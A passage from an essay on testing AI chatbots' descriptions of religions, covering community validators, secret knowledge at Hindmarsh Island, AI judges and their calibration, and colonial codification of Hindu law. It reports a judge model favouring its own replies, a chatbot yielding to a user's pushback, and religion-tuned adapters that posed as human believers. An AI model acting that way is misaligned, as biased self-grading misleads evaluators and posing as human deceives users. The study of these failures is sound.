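Kame‘eleihiwa could make these distinctions because she knew the language and the rituals, which Obeyesekere could have studied too. Her ancestry doesn't give her direct access to what people thought in 1779. She relied partly on the nineteenth-century Hawaiian historians David Malo and Samuel Kamakau, who wrote after missionaries had arrived. According to *Aloha, aloha* in the London Review of Books, Obeyesekere argued that foreign chroniclers had imposed the story on Hawaiians' own memory. If so, even Hawaiian sources may repeat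 it. Kame‘eleihiwa also has a stake, since she writes that the spiritual power of Cook's death now belongs to all Hawaiians.

A Sri Lankan who knows how colonial writers misrepresented his country would be well suited to look for similar assumptions in a chatbot's answer about Hawai‘i, but he shouldn't be the one to approve its description of Hawaiian ritual.

### Secret knowledge at Hindmarsh Island

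Some communities have knowledge that they won't share with outsiders. In 1994 a group of Ngarrindjeri women, whose people come from the lower Murray River in South Australia, opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. They said the area had a significance for women that they could not reveal to men. Doreen Kartinyeri, one of the group, told some of it to the anthropologist Deane Fergie, who put it in envelopes marked "To be read by women only". The federal minister, a man, had a female adviser read the envelopes and banned the bridge for 25 years. Courts later overturned the ban for legal reasons that didn't depend on whether the knowledge was genuine.

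Other Ngarrindjeri women said they had never heard of this knowledge or didn't believe in it. The state government set up a royal commission, which concluded in December 1995 that the women who made the claim had fabricated it to stop the bridge. Kartinyeri and her supporters had refused to give evidence, saying they had a duty to protect the knowledge, and the commission never saw what was in the envelopes.

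The developers then sued the minister, Fergie and others for their losses. Kartinyeri gave evidence this time, and Justice John von Doussa examined the commission's main reasons in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2001).

| The commission's reason | What the judge heard or decided |
|---|---|
| The claim emerged only when construction was about to start | Genuine secret knowledge would emerge late, but so would an invention |
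| Anthropologists had never recorded it | Gaps in the literature were consistent with the claim |
| Only Kartinyeri knew it | Nine other Ngarrindjeri women testified that they believed it |
| It was illogical | Calling a spiritual belief irrational was inappropriate |

Von Doussa wrote in the summary that the Federal Court of Australia (2001) issued with the judgment that he was "not satisfied that the restricted women's knowledge was fabricated". The developers had to show that fabrication was more likely than not, and they had failed, but he did not declare the knowledge genuine. He also accepted that Dorothy Wilson, the commission's most important Ngarrindjeri witness, was honest, though he doubted her memory.

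His point about timing matters for testers too. If late disclosure is just as likely whether a claim is true or false, it isn't evidence either way. The same is partly true of other members' ignorance. The judge described a system in which many people may know the outer layers of a tradition but only a few senior people know the inner ones, so a woman who has never heard of a belief may not have been told about it. But no one could disprove a secret tradition if every denial counted for nothing, so it mattered that several women supported Kartinyeri's account under cross-examination.

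### When a validator can't give the answer

A chatbot might tell a user what the Ngarrindjeri women's secret is, and a tester might then ask a woman who knows it to mark the answer. Marking it right would confirm the secret, while marking it wrong would rule out one possibility, and enough of these marks would reveal the secret. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can pick out one possibility from 1,024. CulturalBench's harder format requires a true or false mark for each of four options, so a single question could reveal the secret.

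She therefore needs to be able to refuse the whole question. The tester can still score what the chatbot says about the public facts. Here is an answer that she could check without learning anything secret:

Some Ngarrindjeri women say the area has a significance for women that they are not allowed to reveal. Others disputed this. A royal commission called the claim a fabrication in 1995, but a Federal Court judge in 2001 was not persuaded that it was fabricated.

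A chatbot that goes on to guess at the secret should lose marks, even if the guess happens to be right.

The Federal Court of Australia examined the secret material under strict conditions. The judge was the only man in the room, and each side could have two female lawyers, who could not take any of the material away. He sealed his findings about the envelopes' contents. A tester could adopt part of this approach by having someone the community permits to hear the knowledge report only whether an answer reveals too much.

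A woman who holds secret knowledge should avoid keeping a written copy of it. In 1995 some of the Ngarrindjeri women's secret documents reached an opposition politician's office by mistake, and male and female staff there read and photocopied them. Typing the knowledge into a chatbot to test its response could also reveal the knowledge to the company that runs it.

When knowledge holders keep their reasons secret, nobody else can check their verdict, and a faction could use this to remove a sentence that was merely embarrassing. The tester can limit this risk by asking several knowledge holders separately, publishing how many refused to answer, and allowing refusals only for the restricted material. For example, nobody should be able to veto the date of the royal commission, because it isn't secret.

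### The CARE principles

The CARE principles are about who should control data about Indigenous peoples. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019, and Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues explained them in an article the next year. They complement the FAIR principles of 2016, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but gives the people described no say in who uses it. The table lists what each CARE principle might mean for a test of AI models.

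| Principle | What it asks | In a test of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people described should gain from the data | They get the results in a form they can use |
| Authority to control | They should govern how others collect and use the data | They decide what to ask and whether developers may train on the answers |
| Responsibility | Users should show how their work supports the people's self-determination | Testers report back and train community members to run the test |
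| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage | Testers consider who could be hurt if an answer leaked |

These principles conflict with the usual way of publishing a benchmark. Chiu and colleagues released CulturalBench under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Other researchers can check the questions, but developers can also train models on them. A community that keeps its questions private prevents this, so its test stays useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust the scores.

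CARE also assumes that a people can exercise authority together. In the Hindmarsh Island dispute, Ngarrindjeri women gave evidence on both sides. A tester who promised to respect Ngarrindjeri authority would still have had to decide who held it.

Researchers often stand in for the community. *IKTRACE* (2026) is a system for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Three experts who work closely with Indigenous communities judged that 78% of a sample of its results would be useful to those communities and that 65% were in the right category. The next phase is planned to include validation by the communities, who may have a different idea of what is useful.

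The nearest example of an Indigenous-led evaluation comes from Hawai‘i. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes work by a programme that tests pupils in Hawaiian-language schools, the only native-language assessment that the United States uses for federal accountability. The team examined whether AI models could help staff develop test questions from documents the team supplied. The models had to work in a closed system that protected the authority of the Hawaiian language and left the community owning the data.

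The team evaluated the models as tools for Hawaiian educators, so the work doesn't show how accurately the models describe Hawaiian beliefs. A Hawaiian-run test of what chatbots say about Lono or the Makahiki could use the same kind of closed system.

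## Using AI models as judges

Most of the new religious benchmarks use AI models to score answers, because there are too many for people to read. For FaithfulBench, Kadous and colleagues ran 49,950 conversations, and each needed two scores, one before the user pushed back and one after. At three minutes a score, one person would need about 5,000 hours. Two model judges each scored the whole set, for about $4,000 in total.

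A tester can avoid judges by asking multiple-choice questions, as *IslamicMMLU* does, since a program can check whether a model picked the right letter. But people who ask a chatbot about their religion usually get paragraphs, and a judge has to decide whether a paragraph matches the reference answer. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of the Islamic scholarly tradition, uses a program for its multiple-choice questions and model judges for the rest.

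### From written guidance to a score

In one of FaithfulBench's Eastern Christian scenarios, the user has betrayed a close friend's trust and wants to feel forgiven without asking for the friend's pardon. The judge receives the one-page guide to the tradition, the scenario, written guidance for that scenario, and the conversation. It isn't told whether the chatbot had information about the user's faith.

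The guidance for this scenario cites a passage in Matthew's Gospel about making peace with someone before bringing an offering to the altar. The guidance describes the user's distress as "godly sorrow doing its proper work" and gives a score of −1 to a reply that offers ways to feel absolved while bypassing the friend.

Claude Sonnet 5, which didn't know the user's faith, at first declined to help with the shortcut. When the user told it to stop pushing confession, it replied that someone who had honestly faced what they did could move on without confessing, and that this was "just landing the plane". The full conversation received a verdict of −1 because Claude had approved of moving on without confession.

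The guidance largely determined this verdict, but the judge still had to decide whether the reply amounted to a way of feeling absolved or was only incomplete and deserved a 0. An Orthodox priest might have decided differently, so a tester needs to compare the judge's decisions with those of people like him.

### Agreement between FaithfulBench's judges

FaithfulBench's judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, come from different companies. Across 99,898 pairs of verdicts, they gave the same score 75% of the time and scores within half a point of each other 94% of the time. The correlation between their scores was 0.83, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell exactly together.

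When the chatbots had the one-page guide, the correlation was only 0.68, although 95% of the verdicts were within half a point. Most replies scored close to +1 with the guide, and small disagreements between judges lower the correlation more when scores vary so little. A tester should therefore publish both the correlation and the share of verdicts within half a point.

When the researchers reran the same judge with the same guidance, about 3% of its verdicts switched between favourable and unfavourable. At that rate, about 3,000 of one judge's verdicts would change on a rerun. The averages moved by only 0.03, so they are much more reliable than any single verdict.

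Gemini 3.6 Flash was also one of the five chatbots in the test. When the chatbots didn't know the user's faith, Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 0.12, while Opus gave them 0.09. Kadous and colleagues call this a real but small self-preference. That description may be too strong, because Gemini also scored Inkling, another company's model, higher than Opus did, and by a slightly larger margin (0.04).

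No human raters scored the full set. Reviewers for three traditions looked at some of the judges' verdicts, but they could see each verdict while deciding whether to approve it, which makes agreement more likely.

FaithfulBench grew out of *JaleesBench*, an earlier benchmark for Sunni Islam. Kadous and Olsen (2026) call agreement between the two *JaleesBench* judges, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the benchmark's "calibration instrument". The judges gave the same score 66% of the time, and Opus scored replies 0.22 higher on average. That difference is three times the gap between Catholics and Protestants in FaithfulBench's main results. Without scores from Muslims, nobody can tell whether Opus was too generous or Gemini too strict. Kadous and Olsen plan to have a panel of scholars review a sample of the judged conversations.

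### How CEFE-AI checked its judges

CEFE-AI used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to count mentions of religion. Wingate and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's scores and human scores, and they leave further tests of the judge's reliability to future work. Their survey of Americans covered only the questions, not the chatbots' answers.

One of the paper's own examples suggests that judgments need checking even when the task is only to find a mention of religion. A user asks what to do after a year of mistakes, and GPT-5.4 ends its advice by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper presents this as a reply with no religious content, but under the rubric a passing mention of a religious leader in a list of options earns full marks, so a human rater might well have counted "spiritual advisor".

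The consortium checked the judge in its conversion study, GPT-5.4, more carefully. Israelsen and colleagues had six people rate 28 replies on a seven-point scale for how much they encouraged the user to convert, then compared these ratings with the judge's. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.90, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.96. The judge was within one point of the human consensus in 88% of comparisons.

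This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can recognise encouragement. But the raters came from the research group, and they rated only 28 of the study's 3,640 replies, less than 1%. Each of the 14 religious categories would appear in only about four of those 28. The judge and the raters also differed by 0.8 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, which often suggested combining the old faith with the new one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the judge or the raters scored these replies higher.

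The researchers chose GPT-5.4 from six candidates because its ratings were closest to the other models' consensus. If all six had misread a certain kind of reply in the same way, this method would have favoured a judge that misread it too.

### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

A second AI judge can reveal the first one's mistakes only where the two disagree. If both mark the same 100 descriptions of Catholic belief, and their only mistakes are wrongly passing the same 20, they agree on every description but each is right only 80% of the time.

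AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested AI judges on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already scored. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human scorers. For one set of chatbot replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human scorers. Some of this gap may come from noise in the human scores. None of the sets was about religion.

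*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that adding judges therefore helps less than expected from their number. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, as cultural consensus theory does, become unreliable when models share errors.

For religion, the shared error could be a secular outlook. Kadous and colleagues read a sample of low-scoring replies and found that the chatbots tended to treat the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as a symptom to relieve, and religious duties as negotiable, which they call a "secular therapeutic default". The judges are the same kind of model, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was both a judge and a chatbot. The judges did mark such replies down when the written guidance required it, so guidance can override the default. The default is more likely to affect their scores on points the guidance doesn't cover.

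*IslamicTurathBench* shows that AI judges can agree closely with each other even when humans have checked them very little. Their agreement was 0.94 across more than 11,000 answers, but the researchers had screened the candidate judges on only 20 questions under expert review.

### Comparing judges with people

Model judges do best when they only have to compare an answer with a written ruling. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) introduced FiqhQA, a benchmark covering four Sunni schools of law. They gave GPT-4o the correct ruling and a chatbot's answer, and asked how closely the two matched. People checked 96 of the answers. In Arabic, GPT-4o agreed with the people almost as much as they agreed with each other (0.68 compared with 0.69). The gap was wider in English (0.77 compared with 0.82).

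Two other Islamic benchmarks each checked their judge on 200 answers. *SAHM* (2026), which includes questions about Islamic finance, found that its judge's assessments closely tracked those of experts. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), the judge agreed with people 79% of the time.

Model judges do much worse when they have to find the errors in a description themselves. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice. No model judge found more than 48% of the errors these speakers found. The judges often missed the connotations of a detail. For example, an AI story might use jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Giving the judges a list of error types with examples helped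 them find more errors.

A judge can also work well for one community and fail for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes. Each person scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. Five model judges scored the same stories with the same rubric.

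| Community | Correlation between judges and people | Agreement among the people |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain why the AI judges did so much worse on AmaXhosa stories. Human raters gave the Xichangana stories an average score of 24.5, while the AI judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The exact figures are uncertain because each community had about four raters and 40 stories, but the differences are large.

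### Reporting agreement by branch

The same problem can occur within a religion. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers as pass or fail, 800 about a branch with 80% of adherents and 200 about a branch with 20%. It matches validators from the large branch 90% of the time and validators from the small branch 50% of the time.

| Branch | Answers | Verdicts that match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 720 | 90% |
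| Small | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

A tester who published only the 82% figure would hide that the judge did no better than chance on the small branch. That branch supplied a fifth of the answers but more than half of the mismatches.

*Jury Duty* (2026) argues that agreement with human raters doesn't show whose judgments a model approximates. The study compares AI judges of images with separate groups of raters from different cultures, and warns that a judge's cultural leaning can affect rankings and the training of new models. Work on religious benchmarks already uses judges in training. In a companion experiment to FaithfulBench, Kadous and colleagues used a judge to select replies for training a small model, so the new model could repeat the judge's mistakes about any branch of a religion.

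### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, a tester has people score a sample of the answers and uses their scores to check and correct the judge's. She should sample each branch equally, because a sample of 100 answers drawn in proportion to population would include only 20 from the small branch. Validators from each branch then score that branch's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should score each answer, so that she can measure how closely they agree.

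Next she corrects the agreement for chance. The usual measure for pass-or-fail verdicts is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and a model judge each decided whether AI responses fitted documented cultural norms. They agreed on 85.7% of 105 labels. The people passed 59.0% and the judge passed 48.6%. Two raters passing responses at random at those rates would agree about 49.7% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.857 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497), or 0.72.

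The correction matters most when nearly every answer gets the same verdict, a problem that *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also describes. If validators pass 95 answers out of 100 and the judge passes all 100, they agree 95% of the time, but kappa is 0 because the judge missed all five bad answers.

Kappa doesn't remove the need to report branches separately. If the judge and the validators in the two-branch example each passed half the answers from each branch, kappa would be 0.8 for the large branch and 0 for the small one. The combined figure would be 0.64, which still hides that the judge agrees with the small branch's validators no more often than chance would predict.

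The tester can then correct the judge's average score:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + (validators' average − judge's average on the sample)

In *The Culture Within*, human raters passed 10.4 percentage points more of the sample than the AI judge did. If the judge had, hypothetically, passed 50% of all the responses, adding that difference would give a corrected pass rate of about 60%. With only 105 labels, the correction has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if every label is independent.

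She needs a separate correction for each branch. To compare chatbots, she also needs one for each chatbot, because the judge may give higher scores to one company's style. Adding the same number to every chatbot's score would leave their ranking unchanged.

Correcting the judges' average doesn't make their individual scores reliable. Subtracting about 40 points would bring their average for the Xichangana stories close to the average people gave. A similar correction could fix the AmaXhosa average, but the judges' scores would still be a poor guide to which AmaXhosa stories were good. People should score the answers for any branch where the judge's scores are a poor guide to which answers are good.

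The tester can decide how much agreement is enough by comparing the judge with the validators. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, did this with three experts and 50 answers. The researchers left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or a panel of models came closer to the other two experts' average. The panel came closer in all three cases. A tester could repeat this within each branch, though a judge can pass easily if the validators disagree a lot.

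Calibration takes far less work than scoring everything by hand. If two validators scored 100 answers for each of FaithfulBench's eight traditions, at three minutes a score, they would need 80 hours in total. Dividing the traditions into branches would take longer, and the tester would have to repeat the work whenever she changed the judge. When Atif and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, its agreement with people fell from 0.68 to 0.46 in Arabic.

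## How one faction's answer becomes the official version

If a reference answer presents one branch's belief as the belief of a whole religion, the benchmark's scores will be wrong. If a developer then trains a model to score well on it, the mistake also reaches the model's users. Some of those users may later help write or check new reference answers.

Suppose four vegetarian Hindus write a test's reference answer to "Do Hindus eat meat?" and agree on "No, Hindus are vegetarians." This is wrong about most Hindus in India. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, only 44% of them called themselves vegetarian. Developers still train their models to give the answer because it scores well on the test. A girl in Bengal, whose family eats goat at the festival of the goddess Kali, asks a chatbot and decides that her parents are bad Hindus. A teacher in Ohio copies the same reply into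 a worksheet. Ten years later, a new tester checks the answer against the worksheet and a panel that includes the girl, now grown up. Both agree with it, so the answer looks better established, although all the support goes back to the same four people.

Nobody has yet observed this entire sequence with an AI model. There is good evidence for the early steps but little for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence |
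|---|---|
| A few people write or approve the reference answer | Documented. FaithfulBench has one reviewer for each tradition |
| A developer trains a model towards it | Documented in experiments, and Gloo has trained models that score well on its own benchmark |
| The model gives one branch's answer to the public | Some, such as Bible Society's small study of Bible apps, but nobody has traced those answers to a benchmark |
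| Believers change what they say or do | Indirect, from studies of how AI affects people's writing |
| Later texts and validators repeat the answer | Conjecture for AI, though something similar happened to law in colonial India |

### Fixed rules for Bengal

The East India Company, a British trading company, gained control of Bengal's revenues in 1765 and soon had to run courts there. In 1772 its governor, Warren Hastings, adopted a plan for the courts to apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Few British officials could read the Sanskrit and Arabic texts, so officials relied on pandits (Hindu scholars, mostly Brahmins) and maulvis (Muslim scholars). *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India*, a chapter of *Women and Colonial Law*, describes how officials tried to turn these scholars' advice into fixed rules.

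Hastings chose eleven pandits from different parts of Bengal, and by 1775 they had compiled a digest of older Sanskrit works. Nathaniel Halhed, a Company employee, translated a Persian version of it into English, and this appeared in 1776 as the *Code of Gentoo Laws* ("Gentoo" was an English word for Hindu). Halhed wrote that the pandits had picked out the text "sentence by sentence" from the originals, "neither adding nor diminishing any part", but even if that was true, the eleven of them had decided which sentences to include.

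William Jones, who became a judge in Calcutta in 1783, thought Halhed's code still left British judges dependent on the pandits, who could find a text to suit the occasion. He planned a fuller digest, and H. T. Colebrooke finished translating it after Jones died. For Muslim law, the maulvis chose the *Hedaya*, a guide to the Hanafi school that was also translated into English from a Persian version. Muslims who followed another school or a local custom would not have found their own rules in it.

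The project gave some texts authority in places where they had not had it before. The historian D. A. Washbrook, quoted in the chapter, wrote that Hindu law spread with British support to large parts of society that had never known it or had long followed local customs. The project also gave Brahmins a new position in the courts. Yet even the pandits needed training, and the colleges in Benares and Calcutta taught them from law books that an official paper of 1821 described as "little known and little read". The reading list included nothing from southern India until late in the nineteenth century.

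British demand for authoritative texts also encouraged scholars to write new ones. One of them, the *Malayala Vyavahara Mala*, almost certainly dates from the late eighteenth century, when British officials needed a law book for Malabar in south-west India. A British judge rediscovered it in 1877, and it became the basis for a digest of south Indian law, so a book written for officials came to be used as evidence of local tradition.

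In 1864 the courts dismissed their pandits and maulvis. By then judges had enough earlier rulings to learn Hindu law from other judges. This is a close historical parallel to a model that learns about a religion from text that earlier models wrote.

### How much the codes changed

Before the British sponsored official law books in India, the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb had scholars compile a huge collection of Hanafi law in the seventeenth century, so one school of Islamic law already had state backing. Custom also regained some authority under British rule. In 1827 a regulation for Bombay put local usage ahead of the written texts. In 1868 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the colonies, considered whether a widow in the south could adopt a son for her dead husband without his express permission. It held that "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of law".

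This ruling helped people whose customs differed from the books, but they had to prove those customs. Someone whose family had always followed an unwritten rule needed witnesses, while an opponent could cite a printed code.

Nandini Chatterjee's *Hindu City and Just Empire* (2014) describes a judge who used both texts and custom. Ali Ibrahim Khan, a Shia Muslim, became magistrate of Banaras in 1781. In one theft case, the parties wanted the accused man to prove his innocence by holding a red-hot iron ball. Khan argued for four months that this did not suit a Company court, and proposed an oath already customary in the city, such as swearing by Ganges water. He finally gave in, partly because Sanskrit law books allowed the ordeal. The man held the ball and was not burnt, but Khan suspected a natural explanation.

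Khan published an account of the case and attached the relevant passage from the law books. Chatterjee considers this reliance on texts completely new. But Khan also appealed systematically to locality and custom, which shows that the new texts did not decide everything even in a British-run court. Outside the courts, caste councils kept settling many disputes. The chapter on colonial law concludes that the British sought certainty and uniformity but rarely achieved them.

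### Sati and the pandits' rulings

The best-known dispute about colonial rulings on Hinduism concerns sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. The East India Company allowed it for about sixty years before banning it in Bengal in 1829. During that time, its officials asked pandits which burnings the scriptures permitted.

The feminist historian Lata Mani studied the debate over sati in her book *Contentious Traditions*. According to Rachel Dwyer's review in Times Higher Education, Mani shows that officials ranked scripture above custom and relied on pandits to interpret texts that often contradicted each other. Opponents of sati, especially the Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy, also argued from scripture. Mani concludes that both sides were arguing about what Hindu tradition was, and that the widow herself hardly figured in the debate.

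In *Something like rights?* (2012), another historian, Tanika Sarkar, argues that accounts like Mani's misjudge the colonial state's role. She points out that sati already appeared in many sacred texts, that the British were slow to ban it, and that they presented the ban as the will of Indians. She also objects that such accounts shift attention from the burning itself to the harm done by Western ideas.

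However, Sarkar's evidence shows that official questions changed the practice. When officials asked for the rules, the pandits took some time to find one requiring the widow's consent, and her consent had not always mattered in practice. The police and magistrates then began asking widows, in front of crowds, whether they wanted to die. Sarkar argues that this questioning unintentionally separated a widow's wishes from her family's and helped create something like a right to live. An official version can therefore help people whom the community's leaders had ignored.

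Relying on a scriptural authority can also cause trouble later. Sarkar explains in The Wire's *How Cultural Nationalism and Women's Rights Locked Horns in the 19th Century* that Roy strengthened his case against sati by relying on the ancient lawgiver Manu, who had praised chaste widowhood. But Manu also opposed letting widows remarry, so when the reformer Ishwarchandra Vidyasagar campaigned for remarriage a generation later, he had to find a verse in another text that he could read as permitting it. The government legalised remarriage in 1856. Both men had to argue from scripture because that was what officials would accept.

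The terms of the colonial debate have lasted. In *Can We Please Center Women When Discussing Sati?*, Mani criticises the Indian novelist Amish Tripathi for treating sati as a question of tradition, as that debate did, even though he was trying to challenge the British view.

### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way a description can change the people it describes. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), he called such people "moving targets" because researchers' investigations affect them. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) divides the effect into two phases. First, people change in response to a classification. Then, if they have changed so much that the classification no longer fits, experts have to revise it.

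Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and their patients typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger number to the expected symptoms, and therapists then encouraged patients to find more personalities. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, like gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.

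Hacking lists five parts that the loop needs: the classification, the people it covers, the institutions that use it, the beliefs that circulate about those people, and the experts who produce those beliefs. For Hinduism, these could be the word "Hindu", Hindus themselves, the companies and schools that use chatbots, the answers the chatbots give, and the validators. Hacking warned that the parts work differently in every case, so his theory can't predict that AI will change Hinduism.

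If the girl in Bengal and many others give up goat because chatbots have told them that Hindus are vegetarian, the share of Hindus who are vegetarian will rise. Because of this looping, a survey in 2040 might find that the reference answer has become correct, and only an older survey would show that it was wrong when the panel wrote it.

People can also resist how others describe them. Hacking gives the example of gay people, who took back control of a classification that doctors had treated as an illness. Bengali Hindus might similarly become prouder of eating goat after a chatbot tells them they shouldn't. The wrong answer would then make the community more diverse, or at least more vocal about its diversity.

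### Training a model on a benchmark's guidance

The FaithfulBench paper by Kadous and colleagues describes a two-stage experiment called FaithfulWeights. Researchers trained Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, on guidance from the modules that make up FaithfulBench. Each module contains one tradition's scenarios, instructions for judges and one-page guide to giving advice.

In the first stage, context distillation, the model learned to answer without a text as it would have answered with it. The researchers used a judge to filter the training replies. In the second stage, direct preference optimization, the model learned from pairs of replies to write more like the preferred reply in each pair.

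The researchers then gave the model CEFE-AI's test of how often models mention religion, without telling it the user's faith. Its answers represented religion meaningfully on 1% of items before training, 27% after distillation and 30% after preference training. If the test used all 150 questions in the benchmark, that is an increase from one or two answers to 45. The model's general knowledge remained intact.

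To check whether the model had merely memorised the training scenarios, the researchers also trained a version on half of them and tested it on the other half. On FaithfulBench's scale from −1 to +1, its scores on the unseen scenarios rose by 0.78 after distillation and by 0.90 after preference training, with gains in every tradition. Since the same traditions appeared in both halves, the result doesn't show that training on Catholic guidance would improve advice to, say, Sikhs.

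The result is good news for believers whose tradition the guidance describes well. A practising Catholic might get advice that takes her faith seriously without having to mention it. But the model also learns the guidance's mistakes. When Kadous and colleagues reported the experiment, they still labelled every module except the Jewish one as a draft awaiting scholarly review.

A measuring tool can become a source of doctrine in this way. To score replies, FaithfulBench had to define a good Buddhist or Protestant answer, and training then taught the model to give people answers that fit those definitions. A higher score afterwards shows that the model has moved closer to the FaithfulBench guidance, but not whether Buddhists or Protestants would agree with that guidance.

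Training also makes the guidance harder to remove. In the experiment, a guide in the prompt lost some of its effect when up to 12,000 tokens of unrelated text separated it from the user's problem. The trained model did better at every distance, and its performance fell about half as fast. That makes training attractive to developers. But a Methodist can read a one-page guide and ask the developer to delete a sentence she objects to. She can't do that with a trained model, because the guidance is spread across billions of numbers.

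A much smaller project, *weird sft adapters*, shows how a label can hide the choice of branch. It is a set of add-ons that steer a model towards one of six religions. "Christianity" means Roman Catholicism, "Islam" means Sunni Islam, and "Hinduism" leans towards Vaishnavism, the worship of Vishnu, and a pure or "sattvic" way of life, which usually excludes meat. The documentation states these choices, but someone using a chatbot built on the Hindu add-on might never see it. Six of the seven versions trained on religious material stopped presenting themselves as AI and answered open questions as a particular human believer, even when the prompt named no religion.

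### Whether people adopt the model's version

The best evidence that AI narrows cultural expression comes from studies of writing. Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions. According to *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%, and the Indians' writing moved towards American patterns in content and style. The email study also cites research in which people's stated opinions shifted towards the view the model promoted.

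These findings make it plausible that a chatbot could change how people describe their religion, but they don't show that it changes what people believe. An Indian who accepts an American phrase about Diwali may celebrate it as before, and may go back to her own phrases when the suggestions stop.

Measuring the effect is also difficult. Many researchers convert texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists using a measure called cosine similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the result depends on how long the texts are. If AI suggestions led everyone to write 300 words about Diwali instead of 50, the measure could change even if people's accounts of the festival were no less varied.

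Believers may have fewer chances to notice a wrong answer if they stop consulting other sources. Wingate and colleagues report that AI answers make up a growing share of the information people encounter, and that visits to public websites have fallen measurably. A temple's website might explain that its members offer goat to Kali, but that won't help the girl in Bengal if she never visits the site. She may also trust the chatbot too much, like the Muslims in an earlier study who preferred AI answers and missed serious faults in them.

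To test the missing step, researchers could ask several hundred Bengali Hindus to describe their festivals, have half use a chatbot for their religious questions for six months, and then ask everyone again. If the chatbot group's answers became more alike, or moved towards vegetarianism, the conjecture would have some support.

### Dates, dissents and appeals

A tester can make an answer easier to challenge by publishing the answer's history alongside it. Here is an invented example of such a record for the question about meat.

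| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Many Hindus are vegetarian, but many others eat meat. Most avoid beef." |
| Version | 2, December 2026. Version 1 said "No, Hindus are vegetarians." |
| Evidence | Pew Research Center survey of India, published in 2021 |
| Validators | Nine, from five regions. Seven approved |
| Dissent | Two Vaishnavas wanted the answer to add that vegetarianism is the ideal |
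| Appeal | A Bengali Hindu challenged version 1, and the tester accepted the appeal |
| Next review | December 2029, or when a newer survey appears |

FaithfulBench already does part of this. Its reviewers can approve or flag each item they check and suggest new wording. According to Kadous and colleagues, a finished review becomes a permanent record, and corrections go into new versions that credit the reviewer. The Protestant scenarios they stopped using also remain open to review, so readers can learn from the failed version. But the reviewers belong to the team, so the record wouldn't include an objection from a Reform Jew nobody had asked.

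Recording dissents prevents a vote of seven to two from being reported as "Hindus believe", but a recorded dissent can also come to be treated as the position of a whole group. For example, two twelfth-century Indian jurists disagreed about whether a son became co-owner of the family estate at birth or only when his father died or became incapacitated. Colebrooke treated their views as two schools of Hindu law, and divided one of them into four regional schools that resembled the schools of Islamic law. Some historians think these divisions were a mistake. A tester who records "the Vaishnava view" after hearing from two Vaishnavas could likewise create a position that other Vaishnavas don't share.

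Rotating the panel gives more people a say. A panel of nine could replace three members each year, so nobody would serve more than three years. Rotation helps little if the same organisation always picks the replacements, and a very small religion may run out of willing members. New validators may also have learned the current answer from a chatbot. The tester should ask them to write their own answers before seeing the current one, and try to include some people who rarely use AI.

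Expiry dates should depend on the kind of claim. A sentence about what the Council of Trent decreed in 1551 needs rechecking only if historians find new evidence. A percentage from a survey might expire after five years. When it does, the tester should leave the old answer visible with its date, because a later tester will need it to detect a looping effect.

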